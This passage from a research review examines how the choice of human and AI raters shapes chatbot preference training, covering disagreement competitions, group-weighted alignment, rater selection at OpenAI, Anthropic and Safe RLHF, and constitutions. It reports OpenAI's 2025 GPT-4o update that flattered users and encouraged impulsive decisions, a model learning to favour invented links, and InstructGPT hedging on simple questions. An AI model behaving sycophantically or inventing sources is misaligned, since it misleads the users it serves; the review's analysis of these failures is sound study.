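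A developer could use such a model to find items worth sending to more raters. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot test that relies on an AI judge. For 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in all 21 cases the judge preferred the reply that complied.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions in which teams predict rater disagreement on the same datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the share of raters who gave each answer, and the other was to predict each rater's answer.

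| Dataset | What raters judged | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply on social media is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
| Paraphrase Detection | How far two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 |

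The next table shows the errors of the top three teams and of a baseline that always predicts the most common answer or distribution. The first number in each cell is the error for the shares, and the second is the error for individual raters. Errors aren't comparable across columns.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 / 0.289 | 0.746 / 0.156 | 1.200 / 0.119 | 0.449 / 0.270 |
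| DeMeVa | 0.469 / 0.300 | 0.792 / 0.172 | 1.120 / 0.134 | 0.382 / 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.447 / 0.319 | 0.835 / 0.228 | 0.983 / 0.080 | 0.233 / 0.124 |
| Commonest answer | 0.518 / 0.316 | 1.170 / 0.239 | 3.231 / 0.362 | 0.595 / 0.345 |

Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. Its team fine-tuned a language model on more than 40 datasets in which raters often disagreed, then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's answer, the team filled the prompt with as many of the rater's earlier labels as would fit. DeMeVa came second in both tasks using GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, with ten earlier labels per rater. The twinhter team trained a much smaller model on pairs of texts and raters, and did best on the two datasets with only four raters, who had also explained their answers. All three teams predicted individual answers first, then used them to calculate the share of raters giving each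 answer.

The gains vary by dataset. On irony, Opt-ICL's predicted shares were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the baseline, and it predicted 71 percent of individual answers correctly, compared with the baseline's 68 percent. On paraphrases, twinhter reduced the error for individual raters by more than three-quarters, but the test set had only 50 items.

A rater's earlier labels were far more useful than demographics to the teams that used large language models. Opt-ICL reports large gains from adding examples of a rater's labels and a negligible difference from adding demographic details. One team with a smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. These results mostly agree with those of Orlikowski and colleagues.

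In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report that their models copied raters' obvious habits well, such as one rater's frequent use of 0 on the paraphrase scale. But the models often predicted that everyone would agree on an item that only looked straightforward. In one example, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and another person replies, "How old are you?" More than half the raters found this ironic. A developer who relied on predicted ratings could therefore miss the disagreements that nobody had expected.

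None of the four datasets involves judgments about harm, although the 2023 edition covered hate speech and misogyny. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well the systems would predict new raters' labels.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Even with accurate predictions for every group, a developer has to decide what the chatbot should maximize. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), cited by Xu and colleagues in their paper on disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), trains for the worst-served group instead of the average. Suppose 80 percent of users rate one reply 9 and the rest rate it 3, while the same two groups rate another reply 7 and 6. The first reply has the higher average, 7.8 against 6.8, but a developer using the max–min rule would choose the second because its lowest group rating is 6 instead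 of 3.

The rule's results depend heavily on how the groups are defined. Most of us would accept the majority's small loss if the 20 percent are people in crisis, but if they are people who enjoy racist jokes, their low score is no reason to change anything. Dividing the population more finely also makes it more likely that a tiny group with unusual tastes determines the result.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) propose a less drastic method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. It gives different users different replies and guarantees every named group the same limit on distortion that Nash learning achieves for the population as a whole. The groups can overlap, so one user may count as both young and religious. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply, the method can get close to the best possible result for that group.

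They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, meaning that the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would have been worth 8 percent more to its members than what they got. Under ordinary Nash learning, the figure was 1.28, or 28 percent more. Coffee is an easy case because few people mind if a neighbour gets a different cup, whereas people who think a chatbot should always disclose what it is want it to do so for everyone.

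### What these methods cost

Most of these methods need several labels per item, or many labels per rater. A reward model that predicts spread can reduce labelling costs because it estimates disagreement on items that only a few people have labelled, but the labels it learns from still cost money. Small groups are particularly expensive to measure. In Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, the error for a group depends on how many of its members took part, so measuring a group that makes up 5 percent of the population as precisely as the whole population takes about 20 times as many raters. Training and running several versions of a chatbot also costs more than running one.

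Predicting individual raters requires a dataset that links each person's labels. This creates a privacy risk, because labels on suicide, religion or politics can reveal a lot about the rater. Replacing names with numbers helps only partly. If raters also explain their answers, their habits may identify them, as happened in Chen and colleagues' study. A developer can lower the risk by publishing only the shares, as Halpern and colleagues' method allows, but outsiders then can't check whether most of the objections came from one group.

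Serving different replies to different groups extends the problem to users. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires information about each user's groups during training and whenever the chatbot replies. They expect this information to come from settings, custom instructions and the chatbot's stored memory of the user. The operator of a mental health chatbot that adjusted its replies to a user's religion or psychiatric history would need a very good reason to hold that information, and probably the user's explicit consent.

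Every method also requires someone to choose the weights. In jury learning they are the seats on the jury, and in a cautious score they are the chosen percentile. Halpern and colleagues' reward models take their weights from the rater pool, so whoever recruits the pool sets them. Standard training has weights too, but they follow from the mix of raters, the choice of candidate replies and the strength of a penalty that engineers may have set for different reasons. A developer who picks a jury at least has to write down how many seats Carla gets, so other people can object to the number.

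## Experiments that train models on labels from different groups

Surveys can show that women rate more replies as toxic than men do, but a developer also needs to know whether a chatbot trained on women's labels would behave differently. The direct way to find out is to train separate models on different people's labels, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Few researchers have done this. Jha measured how much experts and crowdworkers disagree but trained no models on their labels, and treats the effect on reward models as a conjecture.

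### Ratings from 1,095 people

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five exchanges about gender and rated the replies for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three people rating each reply.

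The replies came from a small model without safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Many replies were far worse than anything a commercial chatbot would produce. When asked in one prompt why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid", the model simply gave reasons.

Raters differed by at least one point on 85 percent of the replies. The researchers then estimated how ratings varied with gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. They report that men rated the replies "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure is a difference in odds (the chance that someone agrees divided by the chance that they don't), not in scores. The last column below shows what each odds ratio would mean if the comparison group agreed with the description 40 percent of the time.

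| Comparison | Description | Reported difference | Odds ratio | Agreement, against 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxic | 18% lower | 0.82 | 35% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotionally aware | 27% higher | 1.27 | 46% |
| Black and White raters | Emotionally aware | 44% higher | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black and White raters | Sensitive | 58% higher | 1.58 | 51% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | 41% lower | 0.59 | 28% |

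The abstract gives 27.9 percent as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness, but that figure belongs to sensitivity.

These differences are moderate, and probably not all of them are real. The researchers estimated 70 demographic effects, so three or four would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance. Seven passed, some by a wide margin. Gender had no clear effect on ratings of emotional awareness, and politics had none on ratings of toxicity.

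### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of replies, one rated better than the other. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' replies from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

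| Ratings used for training | Quality measured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

For emotional awareness, 0.049 means that about five more replies in every hundred passed. All three differences were statistically significant. In all three comparisons, the models did not differ significantly on the quality the raters had not judged. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings were about equally emotionally aware.

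The effects are small compared with those of ordinary engineering choices. In another part of the study, training models with DPO on ratings of both qualities reduced toxicity by 0.159, while training them on the same ratings with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020. Changing the training method therefore made about four times as much difference to toxicity as switching from men's ratings to women's.

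DPO compares replies in pairs, which cancels out a group's general strictness. Women's strictness about toxicity is therefore not an obvious explanation for the difference between the models, which has to come from how the groups ranked the replies, how often they gave tied ratings, or chance.

Chance is hard to rule out. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 replies, so the White and Black training sets probably covered mostly different replies. Training seven models doesn't solve this problem, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings and would all benefit if one set happened to contain more informative replies. A useful control would have been to train models on two random groups of participants and see how far those models differed. Nearly half the participants lived in Germany, so the comparison by ethnicity may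 also partly reflect nationality.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge also makes one result hard to interpret. Conservative and Black raters were more likely to find replies emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Those models may have learned less, or they may have learned exactly what the raters liked but been scored by a standard closer to that of liberal or White raters. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85 percent of the time on 50 replies, which is some evidence against gross errors but doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness the scores reflect. Finding out would have required showing the finished models' replies to people from each group.

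### Toxicity filters trained on separate pools

Two earlier experiments trained filters for online comments instead of chatbots. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave the same 25,500 news comments to three pools of raters, which avoided the problem of groups rating different items. The pools were LGBTQ Americans, African Americans, and a control group of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment.

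On average, the pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and the gap between the control and African American pools could easily have been chance. But the average scores of the LGBTQ and control pools differed by at least one point on about one comment in eight, with the LGBTQ pool's sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Of those comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity, compared with 49 percent of the comments on which the pools' averages matched.

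The researchers trained a separate filter on each pool's labels and tested how well each filter separated toxic from harmless comments. The scores are AUROCs, on which random guessing would get 0.5.

| Test | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, real news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

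The LGBTQ pool's filter did best on the first two tests and worst on the third. It was also less prone than the control filter to rating harmless comments as toxic because they contained words such as "queer" or "homosexual". It gave a comment supporting gay marriage a toxicity score of 0.115, against 0.520 from the control filter. The African American pool's filter did worse than the control on comments containing "gay" and "queer", so recruiting one minority group doesn't necessarily protect another.

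This is better evidence than a comparison based on different comments, and the pattern makes sense. But with only one filter per pool, it's impossible to tell how much of each gap would reappear with new raters from the same community. The labels on the real news comments also came from a general crowd, so a low score on them may just mean that the LGBTQ pool disagreed with that crowd.

*Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) found no tendency for models trained on a group's labels to predict that group's labels best. Raters read pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as two religions, and judged whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. A model trained on non-White raters' labels predicted those raters' labels with 55.6 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A model trained on White raters' labels predicted the non-White raters'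 labels with 58.4 percent accuracy. Models trained on Democrats', independents' and Republicans' labels were each most accurate at predicting independents' labels.

The number and consistency of a group's labels can evidently matter more than whether the model learns from the "right" people. But the raters gave the answers they thought the average American would give, so the experiment provides less evidence about their own values.

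Lerner and colleagues also combined the models trained on different groups in an equally weighted vote. The vote predicted the labels significantly better than a single model trained on everyone's labels for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. This may not support giving small groups more weight, because a vote among several models often beats one model anyway, and the method also helped with White Democratic women aged 38 or over, who were already well represented. A vote among models trained on random groups would have shown how much of the gain came from representation.

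### Five ways to merge the same ratings

Ali and colleagues' best-known result comes from comparing ways to handle disagreement among raters. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways, trained the seven models on each version, and measured how much the training reduced the models' toxicity. The paper doesn't report how many examples each version contained, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the number of labels.

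| Rule | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Use one rater per reply | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives, and that inclusive methods make models safer.

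The result for averaging is evidence against this explanation. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one number per reply and no record of who disagreed.

A simpler explanation is that averaging reduces noise. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.38 among women and also among men. If we treat that as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.65 for the average of three. A model trained on averages would therefore have much more reliable labels than one trained on a single person's ratings, even if all the disagreement came from carelessness.

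Majority voting loses most of this benefit when three people use a five-point scale. If they choose 1, 3 and 4, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Two raters who disagree always tie. After a tie, the label is one person's rating, which helps explain why majority voting did little better than using one rater per reply.

The finer scale helped too, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers kept every rating except the neutral ones and reduced the scale to "agree" or "disagree", toxicity still fell by 0.198. That is less than the 0.242 reduction with the five-point scale, but more than majority voting achieved with all five points. Using everyone's information seems to matter most. Lerner and colleagues likewise got less accurate models from majority votes than from individual labels, as the statistical theory would predict.

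The poor result for unanimous replies is even weaker evidence about dissent. Raters differed on about 85 percent of replies, so the unanimous set had only roughly 260 examples and about a twentieth as many labels as the full set. Almost any training method would do worse with so little data. A fair test would cut the other sets to 260 replies.

Some of the improvement seems to have had little to do with what people were asked to rate. Models trained only on ratings of emotional awareness became less toxic by about 0.146, the same reduction as in models trained on toxicity labels from one rater per reply. All seven models started without ordinary safety training, so perhaps almost any sensible ratings would have made them more polite. A commercial chatbot would have less room to improve.

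Lower toxicity also doesn't measure inclusion, because a model can become very polite without doing what a minority wanted from it. Based on this experiment, a developer who has three labels per reply and wants less toxic output has good reason not to take a majority vote. But the experiment doesn't show that dissenting raters noticed dangers the others missed.

### Principles chosen by the public

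A developer can change who writes the standard for labeling replies rather than who labels them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that did this, run by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The project used constitutional AI, a method in which an AI model compares replies against written principles and supplies the preference labels for harmlessness. In effect, the same AI rater worked from two different sets of guidelines.

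The company's principles came from a small group at Anthropic, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public's principles came from 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region, although the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

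The researchers chose statements by their support across two groups rather than their overall popularity. An algorithm sorted participants into the groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose participants had voted on Carla's rule that a chatbot must always disclose that it is an AI, and one group made up 65 percent of the voters. If 95 percent of that group agreed but only 40 percent of the other did, the rule would have 76 percent support overall, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the effective cut-off of 0.723.

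*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is partly unfair because the scoring lets the smaller group block a proposal. But the scoring protects only groups that the algorithm identifies, so a 5 percent minority scattered across both groups would have almost no influence. It also favours principles that nobody strongly objects to, which may be one reason participants seemed to agree so well.

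The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas. The public's principles put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, using the same training data, settings and random seeds for both.

The public's model was less biased than the company's in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the company's model on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons, was only just statistically significant.

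The model trained on public input matched Americans' answers to political survey questions 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the company's model did, for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. It was more forthcoming than the company's model on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer. People can evidently want a chatbot that doesn't repeat their own opinions, and a developer who collected only opinions would miss this.

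This experiment is the closest existing comparison between a small team and a large representative pool, and its training was well controlled. But it can't show that the public's involvement caused the lower bias. The public's principles were also worded more positively, and they repeated fewer ideas because the researchers merged duplicates only in that set. If a second team of employees had written principles in the same style, their model might have improved too. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had checked how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same gap.

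A vote on principles also doesn't settle how to apply them. Ben and Carla could both support "be honest and caring" and still disagree about a reply that comforts a sleepless user without disclosing that it comes from an AI. In this method, the AI rater decides how the principle applies.

### Models that learn one person's habits

A single expert raises a different concern because the model may learn that person's habits along with the task. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this on three language datasets that relied heavily on a few crowdworkers. These workers wrote the questions or sentences as well as giving the answers, so their habits had more opportunity to shape the data than those of someone who only labels replies.

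Telling a model who had written each example raised its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 52.2 to 56.4 percent. A model could also identify prolific writers from their text alone. More importantly, models were often less accurate on examples by writers who were absent from their training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on questions by five such writers was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in about half the tests.

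To check whether unfamiliar writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 percent of a prolific writer's examples into the training set, without making the set larger. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and on a dataset of common-sense questions. The questions hadn't become easier, so the model must have picked up the writer's habits. Accuracy changed little on the third dataset, which had about 400,000 examples and depended less on its busiest writers.

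A psychiatrist who only labels replies leaves fewer personal clues in the data than one who writes them. But if the same psychiatrist writes model answers, or labels both the training and test data, a high score may mean that the chatbot has learned to match that psychiatrist's preferences. Geva and colleagues recommend testing with people who contributed nothing to the training set. A developer with one expert should therefore pay a second to label the test data, even if the first has the final say on policy.

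### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have trained models on labels from one expert, a small trained team and a large diverse pool and compared the results. Recent studies test related questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates models trained on text that different demographic groups produced, not on their labels. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the pool, but only for judgments of how simulated robots moved. Even a method that filters out wrong labels did worse as their pool grew, because it detects isolated errors, not consistent differences in what people want.

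The experiment wouldn't have to be large. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total, and fine-tuning small models is cheap. Expert time would cost more, particularly since the study would need several experts. With only one, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of using an expert from the effect of that person's outlook. They might recruit ten psychiatrists and train a separate model on each one's labels, then do the same with several calibrated teams and several diverse pools. Every model should learn from the same replies and the same number of labels, because otherwise a large pool could do better just by supplying more data.

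The choice of judges matters as much. If psychiatrists score the finished models, the models trained on psychiatrists' labels will have an advantage, and an AI judge has its own biases. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses a better approach for a related question. It brought back 530 participants from the PRISM project to chat with four models side by side and rank them by their own standards. One model was trained on everyone's pooled preferences and another was adjusted to the participant's own. A comparison of experts, teams and pools could use separate juries of clinicians who did not label the data, people who have been through a crisis, and members of the public, and report each jury's ranking on its own.

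## How AI companies have chosen their raters and what followed

AI companies have chosen their raters without such an experiment to guide them. They have described which arrangements they found workable and how some failed, but their accounts seldom show that the choice of raters caused a particular result. A company that hires new raters has usually also changed the model, prompts, instructions and training method, and it doesn't train a second model with the old raters for comparison.

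Companies also leave much of their labelling practice unpublished. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, gives the age, education and location of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The survey found no further information for GPT-4 and the work that followed it, so the best-documented cases are old.

### Three early ways of selecting raters

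OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of how well applicants handled sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers on a task with detailed instructions. Those who passed were trained and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small so that its staff could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time.

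The contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If each choice was between two equally popular replies, that is a kappa of about 0.45, which counts as "moderate" agreement. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same companies. Its members took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, a difference larger than the reported margins of error. Screening people for agreement with the researchers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will agree with each other on the real work.

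To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it couldn't see where contractors disagreed about them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that the average preference may be the wrong target anyway. When a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, they say that labels from members of that group should perhaps count for more.

The instructions also affected the model's behavior. The researchers told contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with clear answers. At first the contractors also had to judge whether a reply was "potentially harmful", the label that Carla chose. The researchers dropped this question because it took too much guessing about how people would use the text, and instead asked narrower ones, such as whether the reply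 denigrated a protected group. The narrower questions were probably easier to answer consistently, but they moved part of the value judgment from the raters to whoever wrote the questions.

Ouyang and colleagues openly describe whose preferences InstructGPT learned. Most of the contractors who labeled the data were English speakers in Southeast Asia or the United States, and about three-quarters were under 35. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases. The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, whose waiting list had started with OpenAI's own employees. The paper doesn't claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

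Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would be good judges of its replies, so they spot-checked the workers' writing and didn't filter anyone on agreement.

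When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two matched only about 63 percent of the time, which the researchers call poor. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's 72.6 percent, which measures agreement between contractors.

Anthropic also relied on a smaller group than the word "crowd" suggests. By the time the researchers chose which workers to keep, about 20 people had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. At best, if those 20 contributed equally and the rest came from a very large number of people, the dataset would average out personal biases about as well as 31 equally active raters would. If OpenAI's small team shared the work fairly evenly, it may have been the more varied source of labels.

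Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, apparently because they didn't check them. Because the crowdworkers shared this weakness, collecting more labels from them would only have taught the model more firmly that invented links are good.

Even so, the training worked by Anthropic's own measure. Crowdworkers preferred the finished model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 percent of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this. The model learned despite the raters' low agreement with the researchers, probably because much of the disagreement was noise that averaged out over more than 160,000 comparisons. But the crowdworkers who judged the replies came from the same kind of crowd as the raters, so the test couldn't have exposed a bias they all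 shared.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a project at Peking University, used the strictest selection. The researchers worked with a local data-labelling firm and gave about 200 candidates a test whose answer key they had written. They kept only the 70 who matched at least 90 percent of the answers. They then inspected at least a tenth of every batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent or more of the sample. They didn't demand full agreement, partly because that might have added their own biases to the data.

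| Project | Raters | Selection | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Test of sensitivity and of agreement with researchers | 72.6% between raters |
| Anthropic, 2022 | US crowdworkers, about 20 of them very active | Spot-checks of their writing | About 63% between raters and researchers |
| Safe RLHF | 70 of about 200 candidates | 90% match with researchers' answers | 66.5% on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness, between raters |

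The agreement figures in the last row seem inconsistent. If two raters each give the researchers' answer on 90 percent of the same items, they must agree with each other on at least 80 percent. The Safe RLHF raters agreed on only 66.5 to 69 percent. One likely explanation is that the researchers checked labels they could already see. It is easier to approve someone's reasonable choice between two similar replies than to make the same choice independently, so raters can get 90 percent approval and still often disagree with each other. A developer who wants to measure agreement should have the checker label the items without seeing the raters' labels.

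Dai and colleagues also tested asking raters for one overall preference instead of separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed 61.65 percent of the time, and the researchers' approval rate fell from at least 90 percent to below 80 percent. This is modest evidence for splitting a value-laden label into parts, as Coyne recommends.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users rate replies for free by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which gives OpenAI a far larger pool of raters than it could hire. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days.

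OpenAI released a sycophantic model update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the automated tests had generally looked good before the launch and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, experienced staff who know its written standard well, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results, and it went ahead with the launch.

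OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together increased sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check. User ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

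The episode still illustrates an important limit of large pools, which is that adding users can't reduce a bias they share. Suppose someone drafts an angry email about a colleague and the chatbot encourages them. They may well click thumbs-up, and so may a million other people in the same mood. They will only find out later whether the reply did them any good, perhaps after they have sent the email. The favourable trial results may have accurately measured what people liked at the time.

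User ratings also differ from those of the diverse pools that researchers recruit. They come only from users who bother to click, and people are poor judges of whether a reply to them is flattering. A representative sample of outsiders reading the same conversation might have objected to the flattery. The failure is therefore much stronger evidence against treating customer approval as a value judgment than against asking the public what a chatbot ought to do.

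This episode is weak evidence for trusting experts over the crowd, because the testers hadn't identified the problem. By OpenAI's account, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers have had doubts about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about every bad update and a third of the good ones. Of 30 updates, they would flag 3 bad ones and 9 good ones, so only a quarter of their warnings would be justified. Even then, it would make sense to delay a launch for a few days and investigate, because a short delay does much less harm than giving bad advice to hundreds of millions of people.

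The testers were also checking a finished model, not labelling training data, so the case supports only giving a small group with a clear standard the power to stop a launch.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is based on impressions and user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. In the earlier post it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several default personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Under these promises, OpenAI would still use user ratings but would be more likely to overrule them on other evidence.

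### Written standards applied by AI raters

The main reward signal and the testers' judgment both depend on someone's idea of how the model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish their versions of that idea in long documents, which AI models help apply.

Anthropic published a new version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude models use the text to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible replies. These rankings are preference labels, so Claude acts as the rater, and its labels help train future versions of Claude. The constitution is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so other training and instructions should be consistent with it.

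Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one mostly gives reasons, because Anthropic believes a model that understands them will handle unforeseen situations better. It keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. It is much longer than typical rater guidelines, at more than 35,000 tokens (pieces of words) by Willison's count (2026).

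OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In 2025, OpenAI listed consistency with the Spec among the things it considers when choosing reward signals. The latest version, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026, is organized around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. It has also retired much of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

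This greatly changes whose values the labels carry, because a few writers now make a decision that used to be spread across many raters. In Anthropic's 2022 data, crowdworkers defined "harmful". When Claude ranks replies by the constitution, the definition comes from the people who wrote it, as Claude interprets it. Anthropic asked various outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but the company decided what to keep.

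Anyone can read the text and object to a passage, which was not possible with the private intuitions of 20 crowdworkers. If the text's writers change their minds about disclosure, they can edit a paragraph and have a model relabel everything, while a human pool would need retraining. But any mistake in the text affects every label that depends on it.

Replacing rules with reasons also has drawbacks. Anthropic concedes that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test. When Röttger and colleagues gave people only a short definition of hate speech, those people filled the gaps with their own views, and an AI rater may do the same with a broad value such as "care". Worked examples could narrow the gaps, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the reader what to do in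 difficult cases. This is a serious criticism for labelling, because raters rarely need help with easy replies.

### How far AI raters disagree

A written standard leaves some labels unsettled if they depend on which AI model applies it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters for ordinary safety labels by having five models judge chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Two were versions of GPT-4o and three were small Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each pair of models disagreed on between 10 and 20 percent of the replies, including pairs from the same family.

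A developer who switched from one of these raters to another would therefore change at least one label in ten. The figure may be lower for the companies' current models, which are far more capable, and for raters that follow a long constitution. The replies came from a public dataset without detailed guidelines. Still, the figure suggests that "an AI rater applied our policy" is an incomplete description of how a company got its labels.

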